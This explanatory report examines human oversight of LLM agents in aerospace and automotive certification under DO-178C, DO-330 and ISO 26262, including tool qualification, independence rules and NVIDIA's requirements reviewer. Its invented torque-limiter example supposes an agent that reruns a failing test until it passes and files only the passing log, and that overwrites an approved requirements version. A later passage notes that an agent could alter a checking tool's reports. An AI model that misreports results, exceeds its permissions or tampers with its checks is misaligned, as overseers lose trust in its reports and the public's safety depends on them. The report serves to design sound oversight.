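# Human oversight of LLM agents in aerospace and automotive certification: plans, execution and outputs

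## What do LLM agents do in certification work, and what is there to oversee?

Certification is the process by which a public authority decides that an aircraft, a vehicle or a piece of equipment is safe enough to enter service. The organisation seeking approval, called the applicant, must prove that it is. In civil aviation, the authorities include the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). They judge a product largely by the requirements, source code, tests and safety analyses that the applicant's engineers produced while developing it. Any such item that may serve as evidence is called a work product. Cars differ somewhat because ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of their electronics and software, is an industry standard and not a law, but it requires much the same kind of evidence.

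Engineers have begun to use large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to draft and check these work products. Some now give an LLM a whole task and let it carry out the steps. What a person should then review, and when, depends on what the evidence has to show.

### From hazard to evidence

In aviation, certification work starts with a functional hazard assessment, in which safety engineers list the ways each function of the aircraft could fail (loss of control over braking force, for instance) and classify how serious each failure would be. This classification determines how much work the software behind that function needs. DO-178C, the guidance document for airborne software, has five design assurance levels (DALs) for this purpose, which Umer (2025) describes in *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software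 Development*. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, such as the software in a flight control computer. Level B is for hazardous failures, which may kill or seriously injure a few people, level C for major failures, level D for minor ones, and level E for software with no effect on safety.

The level sets how many objectives the developer must meet: 71 at level A, 69 at B, 62 at C and 26 at D. It also sets how thoroughly the tests must exercise the code. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must produce every possible outcome of each decision, and at level A they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

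ISO 26262 has its own scale, the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs in the opposite direction, so ASIL D is the strictest grade and ASIL A the mildest. The label QM means that ordinary quality management is enough. Engineers determine a hazard's ASIL by estimating how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in a situation where the failure would matter, and how well the driver or others could still avoid the harm.

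Engineers derive requirements from the hazards, then write code and tests from the requirements. *Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) gives an abridged example from AUMOVIO, an automotive supplier. One requirement is that the software shall check that engine speed stays between 800 and 6,000 revolutions per minute. The full text is stored in a requirements database. The function that performs the check has a comment with the requirement's number and a tag for ASIL D, and it returns an error when the speed is out of range. A test would call the function with 799 and 6,001 and check that it returns the error both times.

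The number in that comment is a trace link. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) explains that at DAL A, such links must run in both directions through system requirements, two levels of software requirements and source code. Every requirement must lead to code and tests, and all code must trace back to a requirement. Code with no requirement above it counts as extraneous and is a certification finding even if it works perfectly, so an LLM that adds a useful extra function has created a defect.

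Engineers distinguish verification from validation. Verification checks whether an item meets its requirements, such as whether the function rejects 6,001. Validation checks whether the requirements are right, such as whether 6,000 is a sensible ceiling for this engine. Code can pass every test against the wrong ceiling. For more critical items, the standards also call for independence, meaning that someone other than the author, or some means other than the author's own, does the checking. A person who misread the requirement while writing the code will probably misread it again while checking. Zinovyeva and colleagues make the same argument about LLMs: the model that wrote a piece of code is badly placed to judge whether the code needs scrutiny.

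### How an agent differs from a chatbot and from a code generator

An LLM agent is a system in which the model chooses and carries out a series of steps, usually by calling software tools, whereas a chatbot answers a question and leaves the person to decide what to do with the answer. A textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Large Language Models*, describes an agent as an LLM plus a "harness". The harness is an ordinary program that writes the prompts, calls the tools, tracks the state of the task, and loops through reasoning, acting and observing without a person guiding each turn. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) distinguishes agents from plain LLMs by their memory, planning and access to tools. Given a failing test, an agent might open the source file, edit it, compile it, run the test again, and edit the file a second time, without anyone having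 specified that sequence in advance.

In AUMOVIO's assistant, the developer works in a code editor, and an orchestrating model chooses among three tools: one generates a function, one edits existing code, and one verifies code against a set of rules. The developer can also run the verification tool directly on any code, without waiting for the model to select it.

Rule-based code generators for automotive software date from the late 1980s and 1990s. A typical one produces the same code from the same input every time, using rules that its makers can inspect. Engineers can therefore test the generator itself at length and then rely on it, a process formalised as tool qualification. By contrast, Ferrando (2025) describes LLMs in *Watchdogs and Oracles* as stochastic, non-deterministic and continually updated, with internal reasoning that nobody can inspect, and concludes that engineers cannot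 take LLM-made artefacts at face value. The same request may produce a different function by a different route on another run, so a good result from one run is fairly weak evidence about the next.

*Agent-Based Software Artifact Evaluation* (2026) points out that an agent's run leaves a traceable record of the states the task went through. If someone keeps that record, an overseer can later read which files the agent opened, what it changed and what each tool returned.

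### Development tool or part of the product

Discussions of "certifying AI" often mix two situations. In one, an LLM agent helps engineers develop a product that contains only conventional software. In the other, the AI is part of the aircraft or vehicle and operates in service.

AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* describes two of the finalists in a contest that EASA held in September 2026. FOR-DEC AI would help a flight crew organise information and compare options in the cockpit, while Xcert AI helps engineers work through certification and compliance requirements. Engineers have a chance to find Xcert AI's mistakes in a document on the ground, before anyone boards, whereas a cockpit system's mistakes reach the crew in flight.

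Engineers can check whether a requirement or C function drafted by an agent is right, as they would check a colleague's work. When the product itself contains a machine-learning model, the authority has to assess the software, the data used to train the model and the methods used to validate it, as *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* (Military and Aerospace Electronics) explains. Regulators have given this harder problem most of their attention. *Evaluation of an AI-aided Document Framework for Certification* (Stoppa, Katabathula and Frank, 2025) observed that European aviation bodies were working mainly on guidance for AI in service, and that guidance for using AI in development did not yet exist. Most of what follows is about LLM agents as development tools.

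### Present uses

Documented uses are few and mostly early, and several involve an LLM without being agents in the sense above.

Stoppa and colleagues at DLR, the German Aerospace Center, are building a prototype framework around a database that holds aviation regulations from many bodies in one format, so that later LLM tools can check a design against them or find gaps in its documentation. The team loaded the first entries from EASA, EUROCAE and SAE documents while it was still specifying the models that would classify and enrich them. Oversight is already a problem because checking every entry by hand would take enormous effort, so the team is trying random spot checks instead. Each entry has a field that shows whether a person has verified it and another for that person's name and comments.

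In *Enabling Digital Transformation in Aerospace*, Lalchandani, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026) describe a framework that uses Boeing AI. Fine-tuned LLMs generate requirements under DO-331, the supplement to DO-178C for model-based development, and the framework then derives test cases from those requirements. To evaluate the tests, the team plants single faults in sample models and checks whether the tests detect them. The paper demonstrates the framework on samples and does not report its use in a certified programme. Planting faults measures whether the tests can detect errors in a model, but if the LLM writes a wrong requirement, the tests derived from it will be wrong in the same way.

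Xcert AI, a commercial product, reached the final ten of 50 entries in EASA's "AI Olympics", a contest held as part of the agency's AI Days in Cologne on 9 and 10 September 2026. The result is weak evidence of reliability, because EASA accepted only the first 50 entries and conference attendees voted on the medals. The company's chief executive, Marc-Elian Bégin, gave The Air Current more informative figures from a six-month trial with the European Space Agency. The software generated system and software requirements for a mission control system, and its output was at expert level in about half of the cases. Bégin said it reduced effort by 57%, after counting the time spent on review and correction. These figures are the company's own, and they come from work on a mission control system rather than an aircraft. If they are roughly right, about half of the output falls short of expert level,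 and the engineer does not know beforehand which parts those are.

Hazard analysis also has a working tool. Hartree Centre's *Reducing aircraft system certification timescales with AI* (2025) describes how the British research centre helped a consultancy, Novel Engineering, draft functional hazard assessments with AI. The project produced a proof of concept, which the consultancy developed into a tool it uses. Hartree Centre considers misclassifying a hazard the main danger. Such an error is worse than one in a single function, because the hazard's class determines how carefully engineers treat everything downstream. For cars, *LLM-Empowered Functional Safety and Security by Design in Automotive Systems* (2026) proposes using an LLM to read textual requirements and suggest hazards and safety mechanisms. Other teams have worked on related tasks, such as reviewing requirements (NVIDIA) and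 drafting aviation hazard scenarios from incident reports.

The AUMOVIO assistant is the clearest case of an actual agent working on safety-critical code, and it is at the pilot stage. Nine developers, all volunteers, used it for two weeks on their own production tasks. In a survey afterwards, four said they used it daily and four said rarely. One said the output always conformed to the rules, and five said it did most of the time. Zinovyeva and colleagues did not test whether the generated functions worked, and they have no record of whether any of the code went into the product. They say qualified engineers need to review everything the assistant produces.

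None of these accounts describes an authority approving a product based on work products made by an agent. For now, the engineers who use these systems remain responsible for every item, and in practice they must decide where to focus their review.

### An invented example, and three places to look

This example, including the car and all the numbers, is invented. An electric car has a torque limiter, software that reduces motor torque when it exceeds what the driver has requested. It guards against unintended acceleration, a hazard the team has rated ASIL D. The requirement reads: when motor torque exceeds the driver's request by more than 20 newton metres, the limiter shall bring it back within that margin in 100 milliseconds. The code reads the torque every 20 milliseconds and acts only after three readings in a row above the margin, so that a single noisy reading does not make the car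 jerk. The carmaker then fits a motor that builds up torque faster, and the safety engineers shorten the allowed time from 100 milliseconds to 50.

An engineer gives the job to an LLM agent. The agent must revise the requirement, the C code, the tests and the trace links between them. It can write to the requirements database and the code repository, compile the code, and run tests in a simulator.

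The job requires changing the detection timing as well as the one number. If the excess torque begins just after a reading, the third reading above the margin comes 60 milliseconds later, after the new deadline has passed. With two readings instead of three, detection takes up to 40 milliseconds, which leaves only 10 to bring the torque down, and false alarms become more likely. With three readings at 10-millisecond intervals, detection takes up to 30 milliseconds, but the limiter uses more of a processor that other functions share.

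Plan review is a person's check of the steps an agent proposes, before the agent takes them. It is the only one of the three checks that always comes before any damage. Suppose the agent proposes to change 100 to 50 in the requirement, update the constant in the code, write new tests from the revised code, and renew the links. An engineer who knows the limiter will see that no step deals with the three readings. The engineer may also notice that the agent plans to write the tests from the code instead of the requirement, so the tests will tend to confirm whatever the code does. This worry is realistic because in *TraceDev* (2026), a research system for general software, the agent that writes the tests receives the generated code as one of its inputs. Once the tests exist, the flaw is hard to see, because a finished test file looks much the same whichever document the agent worked from.

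In execution supervision, a person monitors an agent as it works and can approve, stop or reverse its actions. This can catch problems that arise during the work even when the plan is sound and the result looks clean. For example, the new timing might be borderline, so that the limiter misses its deadline in two of five simulator runs. If the agent repeats the test until it passes and files the last log, the test report shows a pass and the failures appear only in the record of the run. The agent might also overwrite the approved version of the requirements while another team is working from it. A reviewer who finds this the following week can restore the file, but the other team will already have worked from the wrong text for a week.

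Output review is a person's check of the work products an agent has made. People often call this "validating outputs", although in certification terms much of it is verification. The reviewer looks for errors in content, which can occur even when the plan is good and the agent follows it. For example, the agent might write a comparison that works when the car drives forward but fails in reverse, where the torque has the opposite sign. According to the log, the agent updated the comparison as planned and the forward-driving tests passed. To find the error, someone has to check the code against the requirement or notice that no test covers reverse driving.

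The three kinds of oversight overlap. A careful output reviewer could also work out that 60 is more than 50, but the requirement, constant and tests under review would all agree with one another. All three kinds of oversight can miss an error in the 50 milliseconds itself, which the agent received as a given. If the safety engineers got that figure wrong, an agent under perfect oversight will build a limiter that meets the wrong limit. The engineers have to validate the figure in the hazard analysis and in tests on the car.

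## When do aviation rules require a person to check an agent's output?

In a paper for the September 2026 meeting of Asia-Pacific directors general of civil aviation, EASA (2026) discusses AI tools that approved organisations use in their own work. It takes the view that a tool may not need qualification if its outputs are fully and independently verified. EASA says an organisation that relies on an output in a safety-related activity without such verification should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

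EASA's paper is a non-binding contribution to discussion. But aviation has given applicants the same choice between checking a tool's output and qualifying the tool itself since at least DO-178B, the 1992 version of the software guidance.

### Check the output or prove the tool

For airborne software, the choice appears in section 12.2 of DO-178C, and a companion document, DO-330, describes how to qualify a tool. Both date from December 2011, and neither is law. The FAA's advisory circular AC 20-115D, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), recognises them as an acceptable way to show compliance, but not the only one. An applicant that chooses this way has to follow it in all applicable respects. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* matches the FAA circular as far as practicable,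 so European applicants are in much the same position.

Under DO-178C, a tool does not need qualification if the team verifies its output as Section 6 describes. *Dissimilar tools* (Pothon, 2015), a guide reviewed by engineers at Airbus and AdaCore, adds that the team may combine reviews, analyses and checks by other tools, as long as together they satisfy every objective that applies to the output. So DO-178C does not strictly require a person to read everything an agent writes. A checking tool can do part of the work, but it needs qualification itself if nobody checks its results, so the chain of checks has to end with a person or a qualified tool.

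EASA's paragraph differs from DO-178C in two ways that could matter for agents. EASA asks for independent verification without limiting it to the stricter levels, whereas DO-178C requires independence for only some objectives. EASA also writes about tools in general, so its principle would cover an agent that drafts a functional hazard assessment, while DO-178C deals with software and leaves hazard assessment to the system safety process. It may be a mistake to read much into the word "independently" in a short conference paper, but a team that wants to leave its agent unqualified would be prudent to arrange independent verification of the agent's output.

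### How the use of a tool sets its level

DO-178C sorts tools by what an error in the tool could do to the software. It has three criteria:

- Criterion 1: the tool's output becomes part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error. A code generator is the usual example.
- Criterion 2: the tool automates a verification step and could miss an error, and the applicant also uses its output to justify dropping or reducing some other verification, or a development step that could affect the software.
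- Criterion 3: the tool could miss an error within its intended use, and the applicant claims nothing beyond that use.

The criterion and the software's DAL together give the tool qualification level (TQL), which runs from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5.

| | DAL A | DAL B | DAL C | DAL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2 | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
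| Criterion 3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

The FAA circular contains the same levels, in a table for converting tools that applicants had qualified under DO-178B.

Criteria 2 and 3 differ in whether the applicant uses the tool's result to justify dropping another check. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215*, gives the example of a checker that compares source code with the coding standard. If the applicant claims only that the code meets the standard, the checker falls under criterion 3. If the applicant uses the result to drop another check, the tool falls under criterion 2. It then moves up to TQL-4 at levels A and B, because DO-178C relies on several successive checks, each of which may catch what the others missed.

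Tool qualification requires much more work at higher levels. At TQL-5, the team that uses the tool does most of the work. The team writes down what it needs the tool to do (the tool operational requirements), installs the tool in the environment where it will run, and tests whether it meets those requirements and the project's needs. From TQL-4 upward, the tool's developer must also contribute. A set of tool requirements must describe every function in the tool, including those the project will never use, and someone must verify the tool against those requirements. At the top level, the work resembles developing airborne software, with plans, design, code and tests whose coverage is measured. TQL-1 also requires tests of each function in the outside components that the tool calls, such as file-handling routines.

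An applicant qualifies a tool for a particular system and use, so a vendor cannot sell an agent as "qualified" for all systems and uses. In a single session, the same agent can fall under criterion 1 when it writes a function and criterion 3 when it turns test cases into test procedures.

### The agent as author, reviewer and extra pair of eyes

Suppose a team uses an LLM agent to write level A source code for an aircraft's brake controller. The code becomes part of the airborne software, so criterion 1 applies, and the agent would need to be qualified to TQL-1 if nobody checked its output. If the team verifies all of the code, the agent needs no qualification.

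The checking is considerable, though. Reviewers must establish that the code complies with the low-level requirements and the software architecture, that it follows the coding standard, that every part of it traces to a requirement, and that it can be verified. They must also show that it is accurate and consistent, including in its execution time, stack use and floating-point arithmetic. The team must also test the code. Pothon points out that an applicant with a qualified code generator may be able to claim credit for some of the requirements-based testing, but one with an unqualified generator cannot reduce the testing effort. An unqualified agent therefore saves the team the work of writing the code but not the work of checking it. If the agent also drafts the test procedures, someone must review those too, or the agent must be qualified at TQL-5 for that task.

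Suppose people write the code and the agent's review replaces a human review. If the agent checks the code against the coding standard, and the team claims credit for that objective alone, criterion 3 applies and the agent needs TQL-5, even for level A software. If the team also uses the agent's clean report to justify running fewer tests, criterion 2 applies and the agent needs TQL-4. Pothon notes that when a tool cannot reach TQL-4 because its supplier's records are deficient, the applicant may still qualify it at TQL-5 and claim credit only for the objectives that the tool itself checks. The team must then restore the tests it cut.

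A tool that replaces a reviewer of level A code needs only the lightest qualification, because the tests and the remaining reviews are still there to catch what it misses. This reasoning holds only if those checks do not miss the same errors. Even the lightest qualification, under criterion 3, requires the team to show that the agent does the reviewer's job.

The agent's role is smallest when it only adds findings to a full human review. It then needs no qualification, because people still do the review that DO-178C requires, as they would without the agent. The agent may suggest a false defect, but any resulting code change must be verified like other changes. However, if reviewers begin to skim the files in which the agent found nothing, the team has in effect dropped a human review, and no document will record when this happened.

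An agent can act on files, so it may be able to change the results of a tool that checks its work, a problem that ordinary code generators mostly do not raise. A team might let an agent write code and have a qualified static analyser check it. Pothon, writing about pairs of tools that check each other, argues that the applicant should demonstrate that one tool cannot modify the other's outputs. On that reasoning, the team could not rely on the analyser's check if the agent had write access to the folder where the analyser saves its reports, even if the agent never changed them.

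### Why applicants fall back on human verification

An applicant could escape much of this checking by qualifying the agent. For an LLM, three properties stand in the way.

At TQL-4 and stricter levels, the tool requirements must describe everything the tool does. Nobody can write such a list for a general-purpose LLM, which uses the same weights for every kind of request. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (July 2024) describes a related problem with neural networks aboard aircraft: a network may have thousands of weights performing basic arithmetic that engineers cannot trace to higher-level requirements. A network inside a development tool is no easier to trace. The tool requirements should also identify the tool's failure modes and define its response to each to prevent wrong outputs, but an LLM's characteristic failure is a wrong output that looks right.

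TQL-5 is more promising because the operational requirements need to cover only the functions that the user wants. A team could require the agent to report every departure from the coding standard, but it would then have to show that the agent does so. Because an LLM's output varies from run to run, tests can only estimate how often the agent misses a departure, not show that it reports every one. Fixing the model's settings makes repeated runs more alike, but a reworded comment in the source file may still change the answer.

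Suppliers also change their models. Under the FAA circular, a change to a qualified tool or its operating environment calls for an impact analysis, and the applicant may have to verify or qualify the tool again. A supplier that updates a hosted model may not disclose enough for anyone to do that analysis. An applicant can avoid this problem by running a fixed copy of an openly available model on its own computers, but the requirements would still be incomplete and the output would still vary.

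It may still be possible to qualify an LLM. DO-330 allows alternative methods and lets an applicant supply data that the maker of a commercial tool did not provide. But the applicant would have to persuade an authority with an argument that has little precedent, which isn't necessary if a person verifies the output.

Applicants have already taken a middle route with conventional code generators, leaving the generator unqualified and checking its output with qualified tools. According to Pothon, this has worked for "static" code, such as a configuration or a database, where the team can precisely define the full content of the output. For source code generated from design models, teams have also needed manual reviews and analyses. An agent that fills in a configuration table is therefore a much better candidate for automatic checking than one that writes a brake controller's logic.

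### May one engineer prompt the agent and verify its work?

DO-178C's independence requirements affect who can verify an output. By the usual count, 30 of the standard's 71 objectives at level A require independence, compared with 18 objectives at level B, 5 at level C and 2 at level D. At levels C and D, all of these objectives concern quality assurance, so only levels A and B require independent verification of the software itself.

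Verification is independent when someone other than an item's developer, or a tool doing equivalent work, checks the item. DO-178C predates LLM agents and does not specify who the developer is when an agent writes the code. One could argue that the agent is the developer and that the engineer who prompted it can therefore check the code independently.

One reason to doubt this is that the FAA's roadmap says people should treat AI as an algorithm or computer, not as a human, because describing AI as a person blurs who is responsible. The FAA was thinking mainly of AI in operation, but if the principle also applies to development, the agent is a tool and the engineer who used it is the author.

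The other, practical reason is that engineers can miss mistakes they introduced themselves. The engineer chose which requirements to give the agent, explained what they meant, and perhaps corrected its plan. If the engineer tells the agent that a brake pressure limit is in bar when the requirement gives it in pounds per square inch, the agent will write code with the same mistake, and the number will look right to that engineer during review.

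At levels A and B, a second engineer should verify agent-written code wherever DO-178C requires independence, checking it against the requirements rather than the prompt. Under DO-178C, one engineer may both prompt the agent and verify its code at levels C and D. In its September 2026 wording, EASA seems to ask for more than that, at least from a team that wants to use an unqualified agent.

### Who answers for the result

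Under the FAA circular, the applicant is responsible for performing the planned activities and producing the data that satisfy every applicable objective. The FAA extends this rule to AI in its roadmap, which holds companies responsible for their products, their compliance and their demonstration of compliance, however they create the artefacts. A manufacturer whose agent misreads a requirement therefore cannot transfer responsibility for the error to the company that trained the model.

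The Plan for Software Aspects of Certification is the applicant's main chance to declare how it will use an agent. In this document, the applicant tells the authority how it intends to satisfy DO-178C. Pothon explains that the tool's user states there whether the tool needs qualification, at what level, and what credit the user claims for it. If people will check all of the agent's output, the entry can be short, but it still commits the applicant to that checking.

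Part 21 of the EU's initial airworthiness regulation also requires an approved design organisation to have an independent function that checks its showings of compliance before it declares compliance to EASA. In practice, an engineer who did not create a compliance document verifies and signs it. EASA intends to amend this regulation in its rulemaking on AI, so the details may change.

In the United States, the FAA delegates much of this work to designees, who are qualified people outside the agency and often employees of the manufacturer. The FAA authorises them to examine technical data and, within set limits, to approve it on the FAA's behalf. A designee who signs a report drafted by an agent is responsible for the finding, just as if a colleague had written the report.

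Neither signature can be relied on as a second full review. The person who signs usually judges whether the evidence supports the claim of compliance, and seldom repeats the line-by-line work that produced the evidence. If the earlier review missed a plausible error in a test procedure, the signatory may well miss it too. The authority may not look closely either. The FAA circular provides for projects in which the agency chooses not to take part in the certification liaison process and the applicant satisfies the liaison objectives by producing the listed data. Most of the protection therefore has to come from the applicant's own internal verification.

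### What the FAA has said about AI in development

The FAA acknowledges in its roadmap that its regulations and guidance for the safety lifecycle were not written with AI in mind, but it considers them general enough to apply. Among uses of AI in that lifecycle, it gives first priority to analysing operational data for signs of risk, and second priority to software development, software testing and requirements traceability. Because people make errors in this second group of activities now, the FAA thinks LLMs trained on the industry standards might automate them with more assurance than people achieve by hand. It also warns that an LLM may generate spurious material or fail to comply with some criteria, and it treats the whole subject as a high priority for research.

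The roadmap's most concrete item for applicants is a planned policy statement that would tell them to disclose any plan to use AI in their systems "or in the development of documents", and to discuss a certification path with the FAA early. The agency expected to be directly involved in such projects because they are novel. It scheduled a draft of the statement for the last quarter of 2024, together with a memo on AI and machine learning in the development of airborne systems. The roadmap only describes what the FAA intended to do, so an applicant should ask its certification office which of these papers now apply. Early disclosure seems sensible in any event, because a team will want to hear any objection to the way it used its agent before it has produced several thousand work products.

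Two other American documents set much stricter requirements for human review, but they cover the government's own use of AI rather than applicants' use. The FAA's *Use of Generative AI Tools and Services* (2025), an interim notice with a cancellation date of 23 March 2026, applied to the agency's employees and contractors. It required human review of all generative AI output for validity, accuracy and completeness, and prohibited staff from citing such output as direct evidence for a decision. An August 2026 order from the FAA's parent department, the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026), requires a qualified and responsible employee to review and validate AI results used in a final departmental document. The order expressly excludes AI that regulated companies use or develop. These policies affect how an FAA engineer may use AI to read an applicant's report, but they don't change the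 applicant's duties under DO-178C.

There is little specific guidance on LLM agents as development tools. DO-178C, DO-330 and the 2017 circular do not mention LLMs, and EASA's paragraph of September 2026 states a principle without setting levels or listing the evidence that an AI tool would need. However, Waller's slides from November 2025, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, show "trustworthy AI tools" as a strand of the agency's work for 2024 to 2027, separate from the rulemaking that produced NPA 2025-07, EASA's proposed specifications on AI trustworthiness.

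ED-324/ARP6983, the industry's main AI standard for aviation, was due at the end of 2026, according to *AI-based Tooling* (2026), workshop slides from ELISA, a project on Linux in safety-critical systems. The FAA's roadmap describes the working group's task as writing a standard for the safety assurance of learned AI, the agency's term for trained models that stay fixed in service. The standard may therefore be of little help to a team whose agent is used only on the ground.

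## When do automotive rules require a person to check an agent's output?

According to *A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework Deployable in Systems and Tools* (2021), automotive engineers, much like aerospace engineers, can either verify a tool's output or use a qualified tool, and the tool's user is fully responsible for the qualification.

In aviation, a tool's qualification level depends on how the team uses it and how critical the software is. Under ISO 26262, automotive teams also estimate how likely their own process is to catch the tool's errors, and a high enough estimate removes the need for qualification. For an LLM agent, that estimate will usually depend on human review.

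### How a team rates its confidence in a tool

The rules in Part 8, clause 11 of ISO 26262 apply when a required activity relies on a tool and the team does not examine or verify the relevant output at that step. The team describes how it will use the tool and then rates two things.

Tool impact (TI) concerns whether a malfunctioning tool could introduce an error into a safety-related element or fail to detect an existing one. The rating is TI1 if the team can argue that neither is possible, and TI2 otherwise. An agent that only formats meeting minutes might be TI1, while one that writes or reviews requirements, code or tests is TI2.

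Tool error detection (TD) is the team's confidence that its process will prevent the malfunction or detect the wrong output. TD1 means high confidence and TD2 medium confidence. TD3 covers everything else, such as errors that would be found only by chance. A team that is unsure should choose the more cautious rating.

Together they give the tool confidence level (TCL):

| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
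| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. At TCL2 and TCL3, the team chooses from four qualification methods: confidence from earlier use, evaluation of the supplier's development process, validation of the tool, and development under a safety standard. For ASIL D, ISO 26262 recommends the last two most strongly.

None of the four methods suits a hosted LLM well. Earlier use counts only for the same version in comparable work, and suppliers replace their models often. The makers of general-purpose models did not develop them under a safety standard, and customers can see little of the development process. The remaining method is validation, which Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 Essentials* describes as evidence that the tool errors under assessment either do not occur or will be detected. Nobody can show that an LLM's errors do not occur,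 so the team has to show that it will detect them. A team that can show this could probably have claimed TD1 already.

itemis' *Tool qualification*, a software vendor's guide, recommends assessing the tool's real influence on safety first, then getting as much error detection as possible from the process, and qualifying only what remains. With an agent, most of the work falls on error detection.

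The invented torque limiter from earlier shows that the same agent may or may not need qualification, depending on the process around it. The agent writes the limiter's C code, which is rated ASIL D, so the agent's impact is TI2. If a second engineer inspects the code against the requirement and another team writes tests from the requirement, the carmaker could reasonably claim TD1, and the agent would need no qualification. If the agent also writes the tests, working from its own code, and the engineer only confirms that they pass, an error in the code will probably reappear in the tests. The carmaker could then no longer credibly claim TD1, and at TD2 or TD3 it would have to qualify an LLM for ASIL D work.

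Clause 11 lets a team rely on later process steps, a second tool that does the same task, or checks inside the tool to detect errors, so a person need not do it. *An AI-Based Toolchain Vision for Developing Safety Critical and Compliant Systems* (Slotosch, 2025) proposes a toolchain in which AI tools design the software architecture, write the code and tests, and carry out reviews. Conventional measures such as static analysis and code coverage check the results, and only a few human interventions remain. Slotosch calls the concept primarily theoretical. Static analysis and code coverage also cannot show that the 50 milliseconds in a torque limiter's requirement is the right figure.

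### Reviews that people must do whatever the tool's rating

A tool rated TCL1 does not need to be qualified, but its output still needs every review that ISO 26262 requires for that work product. For safety requirements, the standard highly recommends inspection, a formal examination of the document, from ASIL B upward. A team that uses other methods instead must justify its choice.

Part 2 adds the confirmation measures, which come on top of this verification. In a confirmation review, someone judges whether an important work product, such as the hazard analysis or the safety case, meets the standard's requirements. A functional safety audit examines whether the project followed its process. A functional safety assessment judges whether the finished item achieves functional safety. The standard sets four degrees of independence for the people who do this work:

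- I0: the measure is only recommended, but if the company carries it out, someone other than the work product's author must do so.
- I1: the measure is mandatory, and someone other than the author must carry it out.
- I2: that person must also come from another team, with a different direct superior.
- I3: that person must come from another department or organisation, independent in management, resources and authority to release the product.

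The confirmation review of the hazard analysis needs I3 at every ASIL, because a mistake in that analysis lowers the rigour of all later work. The audit and the assessment need I0 at ASIL B, I2 at ASIL C and I3 at ASIL D.

These degrees are defined by who reports to whom, so they do not fit an agent. A second copy of the same model has no superior or department, so its check of the first copy's hazard analysis would not count as an I3 review under the standard. An agent could help the person who does the review, but if an agent drafts the hazard analysis for a new braking system, a person from outside the department still has to confirm it.

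However, confirmation measures do little to improve the TD rating. Assessors, like the people who sign compliance documents in aviation, seldom repeat the line-by-line review, so a team that claims TD1 for its agent needs to base the claim on its everyday reviews and tests.

### NVIDIA's requirements reviewer

NVIDIA has published an example of such a claim for a tool built on LLM agents. In *Applying AI to safety-critical product development*, slides from June 2026, Di Miscio and Saracino describe how the tool reviews the software requirements of DriveOS, the company's operating system for vehicle computers. It checks how the requirements have been broken down and whether they are correct, complete and consistent. The tool can flag a requirement but cannot edit it, and an engineer decides what to do about each flag.

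The company's main reason for automating is the volume of review. Di Miscio and Saracino estimate that comparing thousands of work products with one another produces tens of millions of pairs, which would take tens of thousands of engineering days to review by hand. They do not show the calculation, but the first figure is plausible, since 5,000 items make about 12.5 million pairs. To match the second, an engineer would have to review about 1,000 pairs a day, at half a minute each. Engineers currently follow trace links and compare the items that ought to agree, so the estimate is for an exhaustive review that probably nobody has ever done.

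NVIDIA chose an AI reviewer over a generator because a reviewer's errors are easier to contain. A generator could put a wrong requirement into the specification, whereas a reviewer that cannot edit the specification can only mislead the engineer who reads its findings. Once review has become "boringly reliable", NVIDIA intends to add generation behind deterministic controls, with the AI reviewers as a safety net.

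To classify the tool, the team divided its operation into eight phases and examined the errors that each could pass on. Five phases are deterministic software: starting the service, validating a request, fetching the requirements from a knowledge base, storing the results, and writing them to an analytics database. Two are hybrid, one preparing text for a store that retrieves passages by similarity of meaning and the other combining the inputs. Only the sixth phase, in which specialised agents analyse the requirements, is mainly LLM work.

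This analysis found four risks. Malformed input from the knowledge base could corrupt what the agents read. Malformed output could reverse a flag in the database, making a bad requirement appear sound. The other two risks are mistakes by the agents. A false alarm may lead an engineer to change a correct requirement, and a missed defect may go unnoticed until late in development. Interface checks can address much of the first two risks. For the agents' mistakes, the slides list mitigation within the tool, guardrails in the workflow and detection by downstream activities.

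The tool is rated TI2 because it can influence safety-related requirements, and TD1 because of the combined defences. NVIDIA therefore expects TCL1, which requires no tool qualification. Its condition is that the tool "must not be used as sole evidence" that the requirements are adequate, so the tool's findings may support a human review but not replace it. The TCL1 rating is NVIDIA's own expectation, and the slides don't report whether an assessor agreed with it or how many defects the tool finds or misses.

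### Whether the detection rating holds

NVIDIA's TI2 rating is hard to dispute, but its TD1 rating is less convincing for missed defects. An engineer can review a false alarm and reject it, but a missed defect produces no output to review. The engineer will find it only by reading the requirement about as carefully as they would without the tool.

Suppose a specification contains 50 defects, and engineers working alone would find 40 of them. The tool flags 35, and the engineers accept all of those flags. If they read the unflagged requirements as carefully as before, they find 12 of the remaining 15 defects and miss 3, compared with the 10 they would have missed alone. But if they come to trust the tool and find only 3 of the 15, they miss 12, which is worse than working without it. They need to find 5 of the 15 to match their results without the tool. The example favors the tool because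 it assumes that the defects it misses are no harder for people to find than the rest, when ambiguous wording could well cause both to miss the same defects.

Later testing can also miss a wrong requirement, because engineers write tests from the requirements, and those tests tend to confirm the error. Even when later work does catch the error, it does so late, which Di Miscio and Saracino name as the danger that every phase of the lifecycle shares.

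The volume estimate is also hard to reconcile with TD1. If people cannot compare tens of millions of pairs, they cannot catch the tool's misses among them either. This does no harm as long as NVIDIA bases no claims on those comparisons, since nobody was making them before. It would be a problem if a safety case cited the tool's clean result as evidence that the whole specification is consistent.

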